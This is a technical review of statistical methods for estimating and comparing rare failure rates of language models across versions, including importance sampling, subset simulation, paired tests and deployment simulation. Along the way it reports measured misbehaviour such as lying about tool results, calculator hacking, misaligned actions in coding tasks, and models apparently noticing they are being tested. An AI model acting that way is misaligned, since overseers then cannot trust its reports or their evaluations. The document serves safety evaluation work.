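Training against a risk score can also make the score less meaningful. The score in the password experiment covers only the first word or word fragment of the reply, so a model could lower it by revealing the password later. Schwarzer and Niekum checked for this by sampling 8,064 longer replies from a larger model, Qwen3-4B. The model leaked the password in 388 replies before training, including 170 that the score would have missed, and in none after training. If the samples are independent, the leak rate after training is below about 1 in 2,700. This result cannot confirm the drop in the score itself, which was about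 40 orders of magnitude in the main experiment.

### Does the tail index separate similar models?

Zhou looked for pairs of models with similar means and tail averages but different tail indices. Before collecting the main data, Zhou set five checks that any claim of such a difference must pass:

| Check | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Similar means | 95% interval for the difference lies within ±0.10 |
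| Similar tail averages, worst 10% | 95% interval for the difference lies within ±0.20 |
| Enough data | At least 500 exceedances per model |
| Good fit | A test does not reject the generalized Pareto distribution at the 5% level |
| Stable estimate | The index changes by less than 0.05 when the threshold moves by two percentage points |

A pair that meets all five must also differ in index by more than 0.10, with confidence intervals that do not overlap. Zhou applied the rules to Qwen2.5-3B, Llama-3.2-3B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-Nemo, using a classifier that rates the toxicity of text from 0 to 1. The checks caught three false findings.

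The first came from a pilot with 2,000 prompts, in which Zhou added random noise to Qwen's internal representation of the input. The tail index rose from 0.69 to 0.97, a difference of 0.28, and the generalized Pareto distribution fitted well. But each estimate used only 100 exceedances, so the standard error of the difference is about 0.26, and chance alone could easily produce a difference that large. With 30,000 prompts, the difference shrank to 0.009.

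The second came from the upper limit of the toxicity score, which cannot exceed 1. A score with an upper limit cannot have a heavy tail, but the indices estimated at the 95% quantile ranged from 0.91 to 1.21, which suggests very heavy tails. At the 99% quantile, Mistral-Nemo's index was −1.01 because many of its most toxic completions had scores just below the limit. The test of fit rejected the generalized Pareto distribution for three of the four models at the lower threshold.

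Zhou then replaced each score s with log(s/(1 − s)), which has no upper limit. At the 99% quantile of the new scores, the fit was acceptable for all four models, and the indices ranged from −0.18 to 0. The completions and their order had not changed, so the heavy tails had come from the scale of the score. A tail probability does not depend on the scale, because the same completions exceed the threshold when the evaluator converts both the scores and the threshold to the new scale.

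The third appeared only at the 97% quantile, where Qwen and Llama-3.1-8B differed in index by 0.139 and their intervals did not overlap. The result disappeared at the other four thresholds (95%, 96%, 98% and 99%), and Qwen's estimate failed the stability check. Reporting only the 97% quantile would have made the finding look clear.

None of the six pairs passed the final comparison. Five were ineligible because their means or tail averages were not similar enough. The remaining pair, Qwen and Llama-3.1-8B, differed by 0.095, just under the required 0.10, and their intervals overlapped.

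This is weak evidence that the two models have the same tail index. Even with the planned 1,500 or so exceedances per model, Zhou's rule would have had only about a 46% chance of detecting a true difference of 0.10. After seeing where the distribution fitted, Zhou moved the threshold from the 95% to the 99% quantile, which left 300 exceedances per model, below the protocol's minimum of 500. That reduces the chance of detection to about 7%, and an approximate 95% interval for the observed difference runs from −0.06 to 0.25. The stability check also cannot work as written at this threshold, since no quantile lies two percentage points above 99%.

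Zhou does not claim that the generalized Pareto distribution is unsuitable for language models, or that the index never adds information. No difference has yet passed the protocol on real data, so it is unknown whether a true one would. A second measure of severity, based on how improbable each completion was under another model, was left out of the final comparison because the distribution did not fit. The completions that scored highest on it included computer code and stray formatting, a mixture that a single smooth tail describes badly.

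### When a fitted tail can support a comparison

An evaluator can test whether a fitted tail ranks two versions reliably by holding out part of the data. Suppose both have answered the same 100,000 queries. The evaluator can fit each version's tail to 1,000 of them, forecast which version will have more scores above a high threshold among the other 99,000, and repeat this with many random splits. The share of correct rankings is more informative than the accuracy of either forecast alone because it accounts for any errors the two versions share. But the splits all reuse the same queries, so this test cannot detect a kind of failure that is missing from all 100,000.

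Using all 100,000 queries to forecast for 10 million extrapolates by about the same factor as those trial forecasts. The forecast is a reasonable basis for comparing the two versions if the trials usually ranked them correctly, the predicted gap is much larger than the trials' errors, and the result holds at neighbouring thresholds. The score must also mean the same thing for both versions, and a score based on a fixed sentence may not. Even then, the forecast assumes that the tail keeps the same shape beyond the observed data.

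With the accuracy published so far, tail extrapolations would reliably rank two groups or model versions only if the gap between them were very large. Even for the share of requests above a threshold, where the average error was 0.76 orders of magnitude, the gap would have to be about 160-fold for two independent forecasts to rank them correctly 95% of the time. A fitted tail is unsuitable for detecting a twofold or threefold difference, for scores that pile up at a limit, or for failures that depend on a kind of query missing from the evaluation.

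If the sample already contains enough failures, the evaluator can compare the counts without any of these assumptions. If it contains none, the evaluator can still use the highest elicitation probabilities to choose which queries to test further. For example, if a forecast puts the new version's risk at a thousand times the old one's, the evaluator can measure both versions' probability of giving a harmful answer to each query the forecast is based on.

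## How can failures too rare for ordinary testing be measured and compared?

Estimating a failure probability by counting failures takes about 100 failures to bring the standard error down to 10% of the estimate. If a query elicits a failure with probability one in a million, that means sampling about 100 million answers. Importance sampling and splitting need far fewer. Importance sampling draws answers from a distribution in which failures are common, then corrects the estimate for the change. Splitting reaches a rare failure through several stages, each common enough to measure.

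### Importance sampling

Let P(x) be the probability that a model gives the answer x, and let h(x) be 1 if x is a failure and 0 otherwise. The failure probability p is the sum of P(x) · h(x) over all answers. The evaluator draws answers from another distribution Q, the sampler, and multiplies each h(x) by the weight P(x)/Q(x). The average of these products is an unbiased estimate of p, meaning that over many repetitions it is right on average:

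E[h(x) · P(x)/Q(x)] = Σ Q(x) · h(x) · P(x)/Q(x)

= Σ P(x) · h(x) = p.

The proof requires only that the sampler has some chance of producing every failing answer that the model can produce.

Suppose the old version of a model has two failing answers to a query, A with probability 8 in 100,000 and B with probability 2 in 100,000, so p is 10 in 100,000. A sampler produces each of them 20% of the time. The weight of A is 0.00008 / 0.2 = 0.0004, and the weight of B is 0.0001. A typical batch of 100 draws contains 20 of each, which gives

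(20 × 0.0004 + 20 × 0.0001) / 100 = 0.0001,

the correct value. The standard error is about 15% of p. Direct sampling would need about 417,000 answers to match it.

The ideal sampler would produce only failing answers, in the same proportions as the model produces them, here 80% A and 20% B. Every weight would then equal p, so one draw would be enough. Nobody can build this sampler without already knowing p, so practical methods try to approximate it.

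### Altering the model that answers

Angell and colleagues' sampler is a copy of the tested model with its internal activations shifted so that harmful answers become common. The weight of an answer is the product of one ratio per word, so it can become extreme. If the tested model gives each word of a 100-word answer 90% of the probability that the sampler does, the weight is 0.9^100, or about 0.00003. To limit this, the researchers can blend the two models' word probabilities, or switch back to the tested model after the first few words, which makes every later ratio 1. They use a tenth of the queries to look for the combination of settings closest to the ideal sampler.

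On the 313 harmful requests from the repeated-sampling test, estimates from 1,000 draws per request mostly agreed with brute-force estimates from 10,000 ordinary answers. Overall, the method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than direct sampling. It also worked for flattering the user and inventing facts, two failures that can occur in answers to harmless questions. It helped most where the failure was rarest.

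These tests provide little evidence about probabilities below about one in 10,000, because 10,000 brute-force answers per request would include at most one harmful answer on average. The comparison also excludes requests for which brute force found no harmful answers. Some published estimates are as low as 5 in a trillion, far too low to check with 10,000 answers.

Angell and colleagues used this method for the rewording experiment described earlier. Across the 309 requests, rewording often changed the probability of harm by several orders of magnitude. For one request, the worst rewrite raised Phi-4's probability from 5 in a trillion to 1.5 in 1,000. Rewording can also reverse a comparison between models. With the original wording of the question about xenophobic attitudes, Llama-3.1-8B's probability was about a seventh of Phi-4's. With each model's worst rewrite, Llama-3.1-8B's was 28%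 and Phi-4's was 19%.

A grader's mistakes can distort the estimate more here than in ordinary counting. If the grader wrongly flags one ordinary answer with a weight of 1 among 1,000 draws, the estimate rises by one in 1,000, which is a thousand times a true probability of one in a million. The method also requires access to the model's internals, so outsiders cannot apply it to most commercial models.

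### Searching for the inputs that fail

Importance sampling can also change which queries the model receives. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tested three small models on school maths problems made from nine templates. Each template had about 100,000 variants with different names and numbers. A model failed on a variant if the answer chosen by majority vote over several attempts was wrong.

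Failures clustered heavily. On one template, about 82% of failures by OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b occurred when a certain fraction was 2/7. The researchers find such clusters with the cross-entropy method. They start with every variant equally likely, run a batch, and shift the sampler toward the names and numbers in the problems the model failed. After ten rounds, they mix the learned sampler with the original distribution. If 10% of the draws come from the original, no importance weight can exceed 10, and the method never needs more than ten times as many draws as direct sampling, however badly the learned sampler fits.

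The largest saving was 156-fold, for Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on a template where one number accounted for 81% of its failures. Most savings were much smaller, and with 10% mixing the median over 52 combinations of model, template and number of votes was just under threefold. The measured failure rates were well above the one in 100,000 implied by "five nines" in the title. In the cases with no failures, Kim and colleagues could only report an upper limit of 0.53 per 100,000.

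The search can fail completely when there is no obvious cluster to find. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) defined low-probability estimation as the task of estimating how likely a model's output is to have some property, over a precisely specified input distribution, when that property is too rare for random sampling. They studied small language models that always choose the most likely next word. The rare event was that the model chose a particular word, with probabilities from one in a billion to one in 100,000.

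Importance sampling did best in the tests, but it had to find inputs that produced the target word, and when it found none, it estimated the probability as zero. The alternative, activation extrapolation, avoids this search. It splits the model's internal activations for each input into a part that favours the target word and a remainder, then recombines parts from different inputs. This turns n inputs into n² artificial combinations, but requires assuming that the two parts are independent.

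### Splitting a small probability into larger ones

An output that exceeds a high severity threshold also exceeds every lower one, so a small tail probability can be written as a product of larger conditional probabilities. Subset simulation estimates these one at a time. RareTrap (Eshra and colleagues) applies subset simulation to language models and needs only prompts and responses.

In one test, the failure was a response of at least 20,000 tokens (words or word fragments) from Claude Sonnet 4.6 at high reasoning effort. RareTrap began with 1,000 random prompts, and the longest tenth of the responses had at least 878 tokens. It kept those 100 prompts and made small random changes to them, rejecting any change that took the response below 878 tokens, until it had 1,000 prompts again. The acceptance rule also keeps the prompts in their original proportions, apart from the condition on length.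 The longest tenth of the new responses had at least 1,719 tokens. The next stage raised the threshold to 8,118, and in the last set 33.5% of the responses reached 20,000. The estimate is

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.335 = 0.000335,

or about 34 per 100,000. It took 3,700 responses, in which direct sampling would have expected about one failure. If all the draws were independent, the standard error would be 17% of the estimate. The true error is probably larger because a changed prompt resembles the one it came from.

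In four settings where direct sampling was feasible, the average of five RareTrap runs fell within the 95% interval from direct sampling. Eshra and colleagues claim accuracy only for the range of probabilities those tests covered. Splitting also relies on near misses leading to failures. If the worst outputs come from an unrelated kind of prompt whose milder versions look ordinary, the first cut is likely to discard those prompts.

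Weighted ensembles apply splitting to partly written answers. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) pause many answers at regular checkpoints and group them by how likely they seem to end in failure. They copy answers in the groups that seem most likely to fail and drop some of the others. Each group's total weight stays the same, so if one answer with a weight of 0.001 becomes ten copies, each gets 0.0001. The estimate is the total weight of the failing answers. It is unbiased for any grouping, because every partial answer keeps the same expected weight, but a poor grouping makes it very imprecise.

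The main test measured how often a small story-writing model continued a given opening with toxic text. Direct sampling found only 13 failures in about a million stories, for an estimated probability of 1.24 per 100,000. With 14,336 stories per run, estimates from the best grouping averaged 1.29 per 100,000 over 40 runs, and the method was about twice as efficient as direct sampling. The standard deviation between runs was 2.00 per 100,000, larger than the average. When the groups were random, 91% of runs gave an estimate of zero.

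### Working back from a less safe model

Developers often have a less safe version of their model, such as one from before safety training. In *Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts* (2026), Pernice and Aranguri blend the word probabilities of a safe model and a less safe copy. They measure how often different blends comply with a harmful request, fit a straight line to the logarithm of that rate, and extend the line to estimate the safe model's rate. The method needed up to 30 times fewer answers than direct sampling to separate requests that the safe model sometimes complied with from those it never complied with in 100,000 answers. The test measured how well the method ranked requests, not how accurately it estimated their rates.

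*Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) needs only one such blend. The failures it measures are security flaws in short pieces of code, which fine-tuning had made rarer. ALE reverses the change that fine-tuning made to the word probabilities and continues past the base model until failures are common. It uses ungraded samples to choose how far to go, then grades one batch of 1,024. From the word probabilities of the failing samples, ALE also calculates how quickly the logarithm of the failure rate is changing at that point, so it can estimate both models' failure rates by extending a line back from that single batch.

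Of 41 estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of direct counts, at rates as low as about one in 100,000. On the short expressions that made up most of the tests, ALE needed about a quarter as many graded samples as importance sampling with a graded trial run, but nearly as many samples in total, so it saves the most when grading is expensive.

ALE's extrapolation is less suited to deciding whether fine-tuning helped. The base model and the fine-tuned one are one step apart on the line, so if the slope is s, the estimated rate ratio is always e^(−s), which depends entirely on a slope measured where failures are common. ALE also gives an extrapolated estimate only when s is positive, and the fine-tuned model then always comes out safer, so the method can estimate the size of an improvement but cannot test whether there was one.

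### Scoring the estimators

To choose between these methods, researchers compare their estimates with known probabilities, but ordinary error measures work badly for rare events. Squared error almost ignores a tenfold mistake about a one-in-a-billion event, and an error on a logarithmic scale is infinite when the estimate is zero. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, propose a penalty for an estimate p̂ of a true probability q:

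penalty = ∫ (t − q) · (t + ε)^(−α) dt, from t = q to t = p̂.

The small constant ε keeps the penalty finite when the estimate is zero. The exponent α sets the penalty for underestimates relative to overestimates. Ignoring ε, a tenfold underestimate and a tenfold overestimate get the same penalty when α is 1.5, but the underestimate's penalty is 4.8 times as large when α is 2. An extra factor makes the penalty for a given relative error about the same at every level of rarity.

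Parulekar and Liu compared activation extrapolation, importance sampling and their own form of adaptive multilevel splitting on three models from Wu and Hilton's benchmark. Their method raises a threshold in stages, like subset simulation, but moves through the model's internal activations instead of its prompts. At α = 1.5, it had the lowest penalty on two models and roughly tied with activation extrapolation on the third. At α = 2, activation extrapolation did best because it tends to overestimate.

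These scores apply to single estimates, but as with tail forecasts, an error that both versions share cancels when we take the ratio of their estimates. Activation extrapolation overestimates the rarest events most, so its errors would not cancel and would make a large difference between two versions look smaller.

### The same inputs and the same failures

Estimates for two versions are comparable only if both were tested on the same distribution of inputs, with the same definition of failure. RareTrap builds 40-token prompts using random numbers and the vocabulary of a small "surrogate" model, and its results depended heavily on the choice of surrogate. With one surrogate, Qwen3.8-27B wrote responses of at least 20,000 tokens 55 times as often as Nvidia's Nemotron-3.5-Lightning. With another, it did so 13 times as often. Nemotron produced repetitive text more often than Qwen, by a factor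 of 1.2 with the first surrogate and 7 with the second.

Some published results use each tested model as its own surrogate, so the models receive different prompts and these results should not be used to rank them. With the small model Qwen3-0.6B as a common surrogate, the estimated probability of a response of at least 20,000 tokens ranged from 0.13% to 100% across ten open models.

Different definitions of failure can be just as misleading. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, RareTrap used a failure threshold of 6,000 tokens at medium reasoning effort and 20,000 at high effort, so its similar-looking rates of 23 and 34 per 100,000 are not directly comparable. For a fairer comparison, the stages of the high-effort run show that about 100 prompts per 100,000 led to at least 8,118 tokens. The estimated rate of exceeding 6,000 tokens at high effort is therefore at least four times the medium-effort rate.

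RareTrap's prompts are artificial, so none of these probabilities is a deployment rate. The provider's safety filter blocked 73% of the initial prompts sent to Claude, far more than would be expected in ordinary traffic. Importance weights cannot correct for this mismatch, because they require the sampler to have some chance of producing every input that matters, and RareTrap cannot produce a conversation much longer than its 40 tokens.

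### When the sampler misses one version's failures

Suppose a new version gives failing answer A with probability 1 in 100,000 and failing answer B with probability 19 in 100,000. It fails 20 times per 100,000 answers on average, twice as often as the old version. The evaluator uses a sampler tuned on the old version, whose main failure is A. This sampler produces A half the time and B once in 10,000 draws.

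In 1,000 draws, there is a 90% chance of seeing no B. The typical estimates are then 8 per 100,000 for the old version and 1 per 100,000 for the new one, each with an apparent standard error of about 3%. The new version seems eight times safer when it is actually half as safe. If B appears once, the new version's estimate jumps to about 191 per 100,000. The estimates are right on average, as the proof shows, but almost every run produces estimates that are badly wrong.

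The same thing happened in the ALE experiments. Reichherzer and colleagues compared earlier and later stages of fine-tuning on code-writing tasks. Dividing their estimates for the two stages shows how many times rarer each method would say the failures became. Both methods use the same graded samples. The last column gives the share of the later model's failures whose exact program also appeared among the failing samples:

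| Task | Direct count | ALE's extrapolation | Importance sampling | Failures covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CWE-400 | 153 | 94 | 144 | 97% |
| CWE-326 | 80 | 52 | 94 | 94% |
| CWE-347 | 13 | 11 | 3.6 | 61% |
| CWE-502, step 9 | 54 | 660 | 1,800 | 12% |
| CWE-502, step 8 | 43 | 73 | 5.4 | 0% |
| CWE-329 | 33 | 125 | 3,300 | 0% |

The direct figures are uncertain by a factor of up to about 2.6. Importance sampling was accurate when the samples covered nearly all the failures and unreliable otherwise. For CWE-329, its estimate of the later model's failure rate was 1/77 of the direct figure, with a 95% interval from about 1/120 to 1/50. The interval reflects only variation among the sampled failures, so it does not account for failures the sample missed. An evaluator also cannot calculate the coverage in advance, because that requires a large set of the model's real failures.

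Changing the definition of failure can cause the same problem. Liu and colleagues lowered their toxicity threshold after sampling, which raised the rate measured by direct sampling from 4.4 to 28.9 per 100,000. The samples already drawn with Angell and colleagues' method then gave an estimate of only 12.1, because the sampler had concentrated on the original failures. Weighted ensembles, which draw every word from the original model, gave estimates of 28.5 to 33.0.

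One remedy is to tune a sampler on each version and draw half the answers from each. The evaluator then divides each version's probability for an answer by the average of the two samplers' probabilities for it. In the example, suppose the second sampler produces B half the time and A once in 10,000 draws. A batch of 1,000 from the combined sampler then contains about 250 of each failing answer, and the estimates are close to the true 10 and 20 per 100,000. This method still misses any failure that neither sampler produces. Mixing in ordinary answers helps only a little, since 100 ordinary answers from the new version have a 2% chance of including B.

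### An interval for the ratio

If the two estimates are independent and have relative standard errors r₁ and r₂ (each standard error divided by its estimate), an approximate 95% interval for the rate ratio is

ratio × exp(±1.96 · √(r₁² + r₂²)).

On one template, Kim and colleagues estimated failure rates of 61.4 per 100,000 for Qwen2.5-Math-7B and 25.4 per 100,000 for gpt-oss-20b, with relative standard errors of about 1.0% and 3.0%. The ratio is 2.42, with an interval from 2.27 to 2.57. The formula for the interval uses a normal approximation, so it is suitable only when both relative errors are small and the weight is not concentrated in a few draws.

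If the evaluator reweights the same draws for both versions, the errors in the two estimated rates are no longer independent. For each draw, the evaluator can divide each version's weighted result by that version's estimated rate, then subtract the old version's value from the new one's. The standard deviation of these differences, divided by the square root of the number of draws, replaces the square-root term in the formula. With 1,000 draws from the combined sampler in the example, the interval for the true ratio of 2 is about 1.75 to 2.28. Direct sampling would need about 3.3 million answers from each version to give an interval this narrow.

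Splitting methods have no equally simple formula because their draws depend on one another. Instead, the evaluator can repeat the whole procedure several times for each version and calculate r₁ and r₂ from the spread of the results. With the variation that Liu and colleagues observed, even 40 runs per version would determine the ratio only to within a factor of about two.

No interval accounts for failures that the sampler never produces, so part of the budget should go to ordinary samples from each version. In the CWE-329 case, 25,000 ordinary samples from the later model would have had about a 95% chance of including a failure, compared with only 4% if the importance-sampling estimate had been right.

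## How can an old and a new model version be compared fairly?

Two equally reliable versions can have different failure counts because the test changed. A release often brings a new system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model), new tools and new kinds of users, and developers also update their graders. To isolate the new model's effect, an evaluator has to hold the other factors fixed or measure their effects separately.

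### What to hold fixed

A fair comparison gives both versions inputs from the same population, uses the same system prompt, tools and sampling settings, and has the same grader judge their answers. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) illustrates why settings matter. In simulated coding work, GPT-5.6 Sol took seriously misaligned actions more often than GPT-5.5. OpenAI suspects that part of the increase came from the new model's greater persistence at the highest reasoning efforts, and it saw stronger effects when the system prompt urged persistence. An evaluator who tested the old version at medium effort and the new one at the highest would attribute some of the setting's effect to the model.

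Developers often write a new system prompt for a new model. Testing each version with its own prompt compares the two products as users will experience them, while testing both with the same prompt compares the models. Both comparisons are useful, but their results can differ.

Tools are the hardest part to reproduce. Files and websites change after the original conversation, and an unreleased model with access to live systems could cause the harm that the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues therefore used another language model to generate the tools' responses in coding sessions. They showed a judge model one real and one simulated continuation of the same session and asked which was real. At first, the judge picked the simulated one as real 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, when the simulator had access to the original session,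 the code as it stood at the time, past tool responses and read-only network services.

One version can also detect a simulation more often than the other. When OpenAI replayed the same coding tasks with both models, GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of tasks, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If Astra behaved better when it detected a test, the comparison would be too favourable to it. Astra had 53% fewer serious flags than Sol across all tasks, and about 57% fewer after OpenAI excluded the tasks where either model's reasoning showed this awareness. This check can't rule out test awareness that doesn't appear in the written reasoning.

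Models don't always behave better when they know they are being tested. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* reports that models which often reason about how they are being graded respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. Models that scored better on the tests still tended to do better in real use, so a test can rank versions correctly even if its estimates of their failure rates are wrong.

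### Paired tests

If both versions answer the same n prompts, each prompt has one of four results: both versions fail, only the old one fails, only the new one fails, or neither does. Let a be the number of prompts where both fail, b the number where only the old version fails, and c the number where only the new one does. The difference between the failure rates is

(a + c)/n − (a + b)/n = (c − b)/n.

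The prompts where both versions fail cancel out, so only the discordant pairs, b and c, matter. If the two versions have the same failure rate, each is equally likely to be the one that fails in a discordant pair. The exact form of McNemar's test therefore applies the coin-toss test to the discordant pairs alone.

For 3 old failures and 10 new ones on the same 100,000 prompts, the result depends on how many prompts made both versions fail:

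| Both fail | Only old fails | Only new fails | One-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 10 | 0.046 |
| 1 | 2 | 9 | 0.033 |
| 2 | 1 | 8 | 0.020 |
| 3 | 0 | 7 | 0.008 |

When no prompt makes both versions fail, as is usually the case for rare failures, pairing gives the same p-value as two separate samples. Pairing reduces the variance of the difference by a fraction q, the chance that one version fails on a prompt given that an equally reliable version has failed on it. If both versions match the earlier example, in which one prompt in a thousand has an elicitation probability of 3%, q is 3%. The expected number of prompts where both fail is then only 0.09 in 100,000, and pairing helps about as much as adding 3% more prompts.

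OpenAI found little benefit from pairing answers to the same conversation, even when it compared a model with itself. For its GPT-5.6 card, it replayed conversations that GPT-5.5 had already had with users, had GPT-5.5 answer again, and compared the failure rates of the two sets of answers. The intervals were nearly the same whether or not they used the pairing.

Using the same prompts still makes sense because it rules out a difference in the mix of prompts and lets a reviewer read the two answers side by side. When the difference in flags is large, the number of tasks flagged for both models may not affect the conclusion. Astra drew 34 serious flags and Sol drew 73. If no task drew a serious flag for both, the two-sided p-value is about 0.0002, and any overlap would make it smaller.

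### Several answers to one prompt

Suppose an evaluator samples K answers to each prompt, so the answers are no longer independent. If q is now the chance that a second answer to a prompt fails given that the first did, the variance of the failure count is about

1 + (K − 1)q

times what it would be with a new prompt for every answer. With q at 3% and 100 answers per prompt, this factor is about 4, so 100,000 answers are worth only about 25,000 separate conversations.

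The coin-toss test doesn't account for this and can give a p-value that is far too small. Suppose each version gives ten answers to each of 10,000 prompts. The old version fails once on each of three prompts. The new version fails six times on one prompt and once on each of four others. The totals are 3 and 10 failures, so the coin-toss test again gives a p-value of 0.046.

A sign-flip test treats each prompt as one unit. The evaluator subtracts the old version's failures from the new version's on each prompt. The difference is 6 on one prompt, 1 on four prompts and −1 on three, for a total of 7. If the versions were interchangeable, each of these eight differences would be equally likely to be positive or negative. The total is 7 or more only if the 6 is positive and at least four of the other seven differences are too, which happens in 64 of the 256 combinations of signs. The p-value is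 0.25, so most of the apparent evidence came from a single prompt.

### Replaying past conversations

Deployment simulation, the method of Williams and colleagues, replays a random sample of recent ChatGPT conversations and has the candidate model write the next reply. The researchers then search the replies for new kinds of misbehaviour and write a fixed grading prompt for each kind they want to track. The share of replies the grader flags is the forecast rate for the new version. After release, the same grader judges real conversations with the new version, so anyone with access to the data can check the forecast.

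The main study covered 20 failure categories for GPT-5.4. Eleven were disallowed content, such as hate or help with violent crime, and the other nine were mostly forms of deception, such as inventing a tool's results. GPT-5 Thinking graded the replies. The researchers also made retrospective forecasts for earlier models. They used about 1.3 million conversations from four deployments between August 2025 and March 2026, about 700,000 of them with GPT-5.4.

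The team registered its forecasts for GPT-5.4 before the model's release, then revised them after release when improving the simulation. Nobody on the team had looked at the outcomes before the forecasts were final.

Each replay covers a single reply. Preliminary experiments with several turns did not improve the estimates much, but a one-reply test can't detect failures that develop over a long conversation as the user responds to the new model.

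### Direction and size of the changes

OpenAI already had a set of difficult prompts, taken from conversations in which earlier models had misbehaved. Nine of the disallowed-content categories had results from both methods, which gives 27 changes over three releases. For each change, Williams and colleagues checked whether the method had correctly predicted a rise or a fall:

| Changes included | Simulation correct | Difficult prompts correct |
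|---|---|---|
| Rate changed by at least 1.5 times | 12 of 13 (92%) | 7 of 13 (54%) |
| All | 20 of 27 (74%) | 16 of 27 (59%) |

These results are also paired, so McNemar's test applies. In five of the 13 larger changes, simulation was right and the difficult-prompt baseline was wrong, and the reverse never happened. The one-sided p-value is 1/32, or 0.031. Three of those five cases were in the extremism category, where neither model had given an unsafe answer to the difficult prompts, so the baseline predicted no change and was counted as wrong. The other two cases alone would be very weak evidence.

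A developer also can't know before release which rates will change by a factor of at least 1.5. Among all 27 changes, only simulation was right in six cases and only the difficult prompts were right in two, for a p-value of 0.14. The 92% measures how well simulation detects large changes that have happened, not the chance that a predicted rise or fall is correct.

For the rates themselves, the median forecast over the GPT-5 series was wrong by a factor of 1.5, according to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026). The simplest alternative is to assume that the new version will fail as often as the old one. Williams and colleagues compared the two forecasts for GPT-5.4 with a score that penalises a forecast p when K failures occur in N conversations:

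score = −[K · log p + (N − K) · log(1 − p)] / N.

A lower score is better. Simulation scored better in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse, and the one-sided test gave no support for the claim that simulation was better (p = 0.66). These are six of the categories, with rates per 100,000 replies:

| Category | Simulation's forecast | Old version's rate | Rate after release | Score difference (×10⁻⁵) |
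|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated facts | 127.2 | 267.7 | 322.3 | +99.6 |
| Lying about tools | 198.2 | 65.0 | 206.8 | −97.4 |
| Calculator hacking | 1.7 | 11.0 | 35.2 | +57.0 |
| Harassment | 36.5 | 56.0 | 63.4 | +7.6 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 15.9 | 25.0 | 15.9 | −1.9 |
| Extremism | 1.3 | 0.9 | 4.6 | −1.4 |

A positive difference favours assuming no change, and the differences across all 20 categories sum to +64.6. Without the fabricated facts category, the sum would have favoured simulation. The result was also sensitive to a data-entry error in that category. The p-value rose from 0.20 to 0.66 when the researchers corrected the old rate from 74 to 267.7.

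Common failures dominate this score. The rate of extremist content rose about fivefold, but that category counted only about a seventieth as much as fabricated facts. The test is therefore fair evidence that simulation did not improve on the old rates overall, but very little evidence about the rarest categories. Simulation had a smaller multiplicative error than the old rates in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate changed by at least 1.5 times, compared with 3 of the 9 where it changed less.

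### Tracing the errors

The worst forecast was for calculator hacking, where the simulation predicted a fall but the real rate more than tripled. To find the cause of such errors, Williams and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 again on conversations from its own deployment. This splits the error into two factors:

forecast / real rate = (forecast / rate on GPT-5.4's own conversations) × (rate on GPT-5.4's own conversations / real rate).

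The first factor keeps the model and the simulated environment the same, so it shows the effect of using conversations from the previous version's users. The second keeps the model and the deployment the conversations come from the same, so it shows the effect of the simulated environment. The two factors can partly cancel each other.

Most of the largest errors arose because the simulation differed from the live service. With a perfect match, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold. The researchers suspect that the main cause was a difference in the software used to generate replies, which they have since fixed.

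The full split is possible only after release because it needs conversations with the new version. Before release, a developer can check the environment by simulating the old version and comparing its simulated failure rate with its real one. In the GPT-5.6 card, the median error of this check was 1.2-fold for disallowed content and 1.5-fold for misaligned behaviour. A good result for the old version doesn't guarantee one for the new version, which may use tools differently.

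If the environment distorts both versions' rates in the same way, comparing their simulated rates cancels the distortion. Mixing simulated and real rates can mislead, as it did for harassment, where the real rate rose by 13% from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4. Comparing GPT-5.4's simulated rate of 36.5 per 100,000 with GPT-5.2's real rate of 56.0 gives a fall of 35%. Using GPT-5.2's simulated rate of 37.6 instead gives a fall of 3%, which is still in the wrong direction but avoids most of the error. OpenAI now compares simulations with each other for this reason, using Fisher's exact test.

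Changes to the simulation cause problems too. OpenAI changed its simulation so much between the GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 system cards that it could no longer fairly check the forecasts it had published for GPT-5.5. Keeping the old simulation running until after the release would have avoided this.

### Changes in the conversations

Comparing real failure rates before and after a release requires no simulation, but changes in the inputs can still affect the comparison. Williams and colleagues tracked weekly failure rates within the deployments of earlier GPT-5 models. For a typical category, the rate varied more within a single deployment than between versions. The differences between versions were larger only for the categories with the most variation, those above the 75th percentile.

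Within each deployment, the model stayed the same, but OpenAI updated system prompts and users may have changed what they asked for. Some of the variation is probably due to chance. The GPT-5.2 sample had about 200,000 conversations over seven weeks, or some 27,000 a week. A failure that occurs 10 times per 100,000 conversations would appear fewer than three times in an average week, so one failure in one week and five in another would not be surprising.

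A simple before-and-after comparison can therefore make a new version look responsible for a change that would have happened anyway. A developer who can run both versions at once can avoid this by randomly assigning each conversation to one of them. Before release, the closest substitute is to replay the same conversations with both versions. Williams and colleagues suggest using the most recent conversations, since older ones may differ more from those the new version will receive.

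### Zero counts and very rare failures

A forecast of exactly zero gets an infinite penalty if even one failure occurs. Williams and colleagues avoid this by adding half a failure to every count. When no failures are observed, the estimate therefore depends only on the sample size. It is about 1 per 100,000 after 50,000 conversations, and 0.1 per 100,000 after 500,000.

For the difficult-prompt baseline, Williams and colleagues forecast the real rate of unsafe answers on extremism by fitting a line to three earlier models' results. None of the three had given an unsafe answer, so the line depended on the smoothing. It forecast a rate of 0.1 per 100,000, but the actual rate was 4.6.

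Smoothing can't supply information about failures that are too rare for the sample. OpenAI does not expect deployment simulation to measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than one in 200,000 messages. Comparing versions is even harder, because detecting a doubling from that rate with 80% probability takes about 4.6 million conversations with each version. Importance sampling could reduce that number, but a new tool may create failures that no old conversation can trigger.

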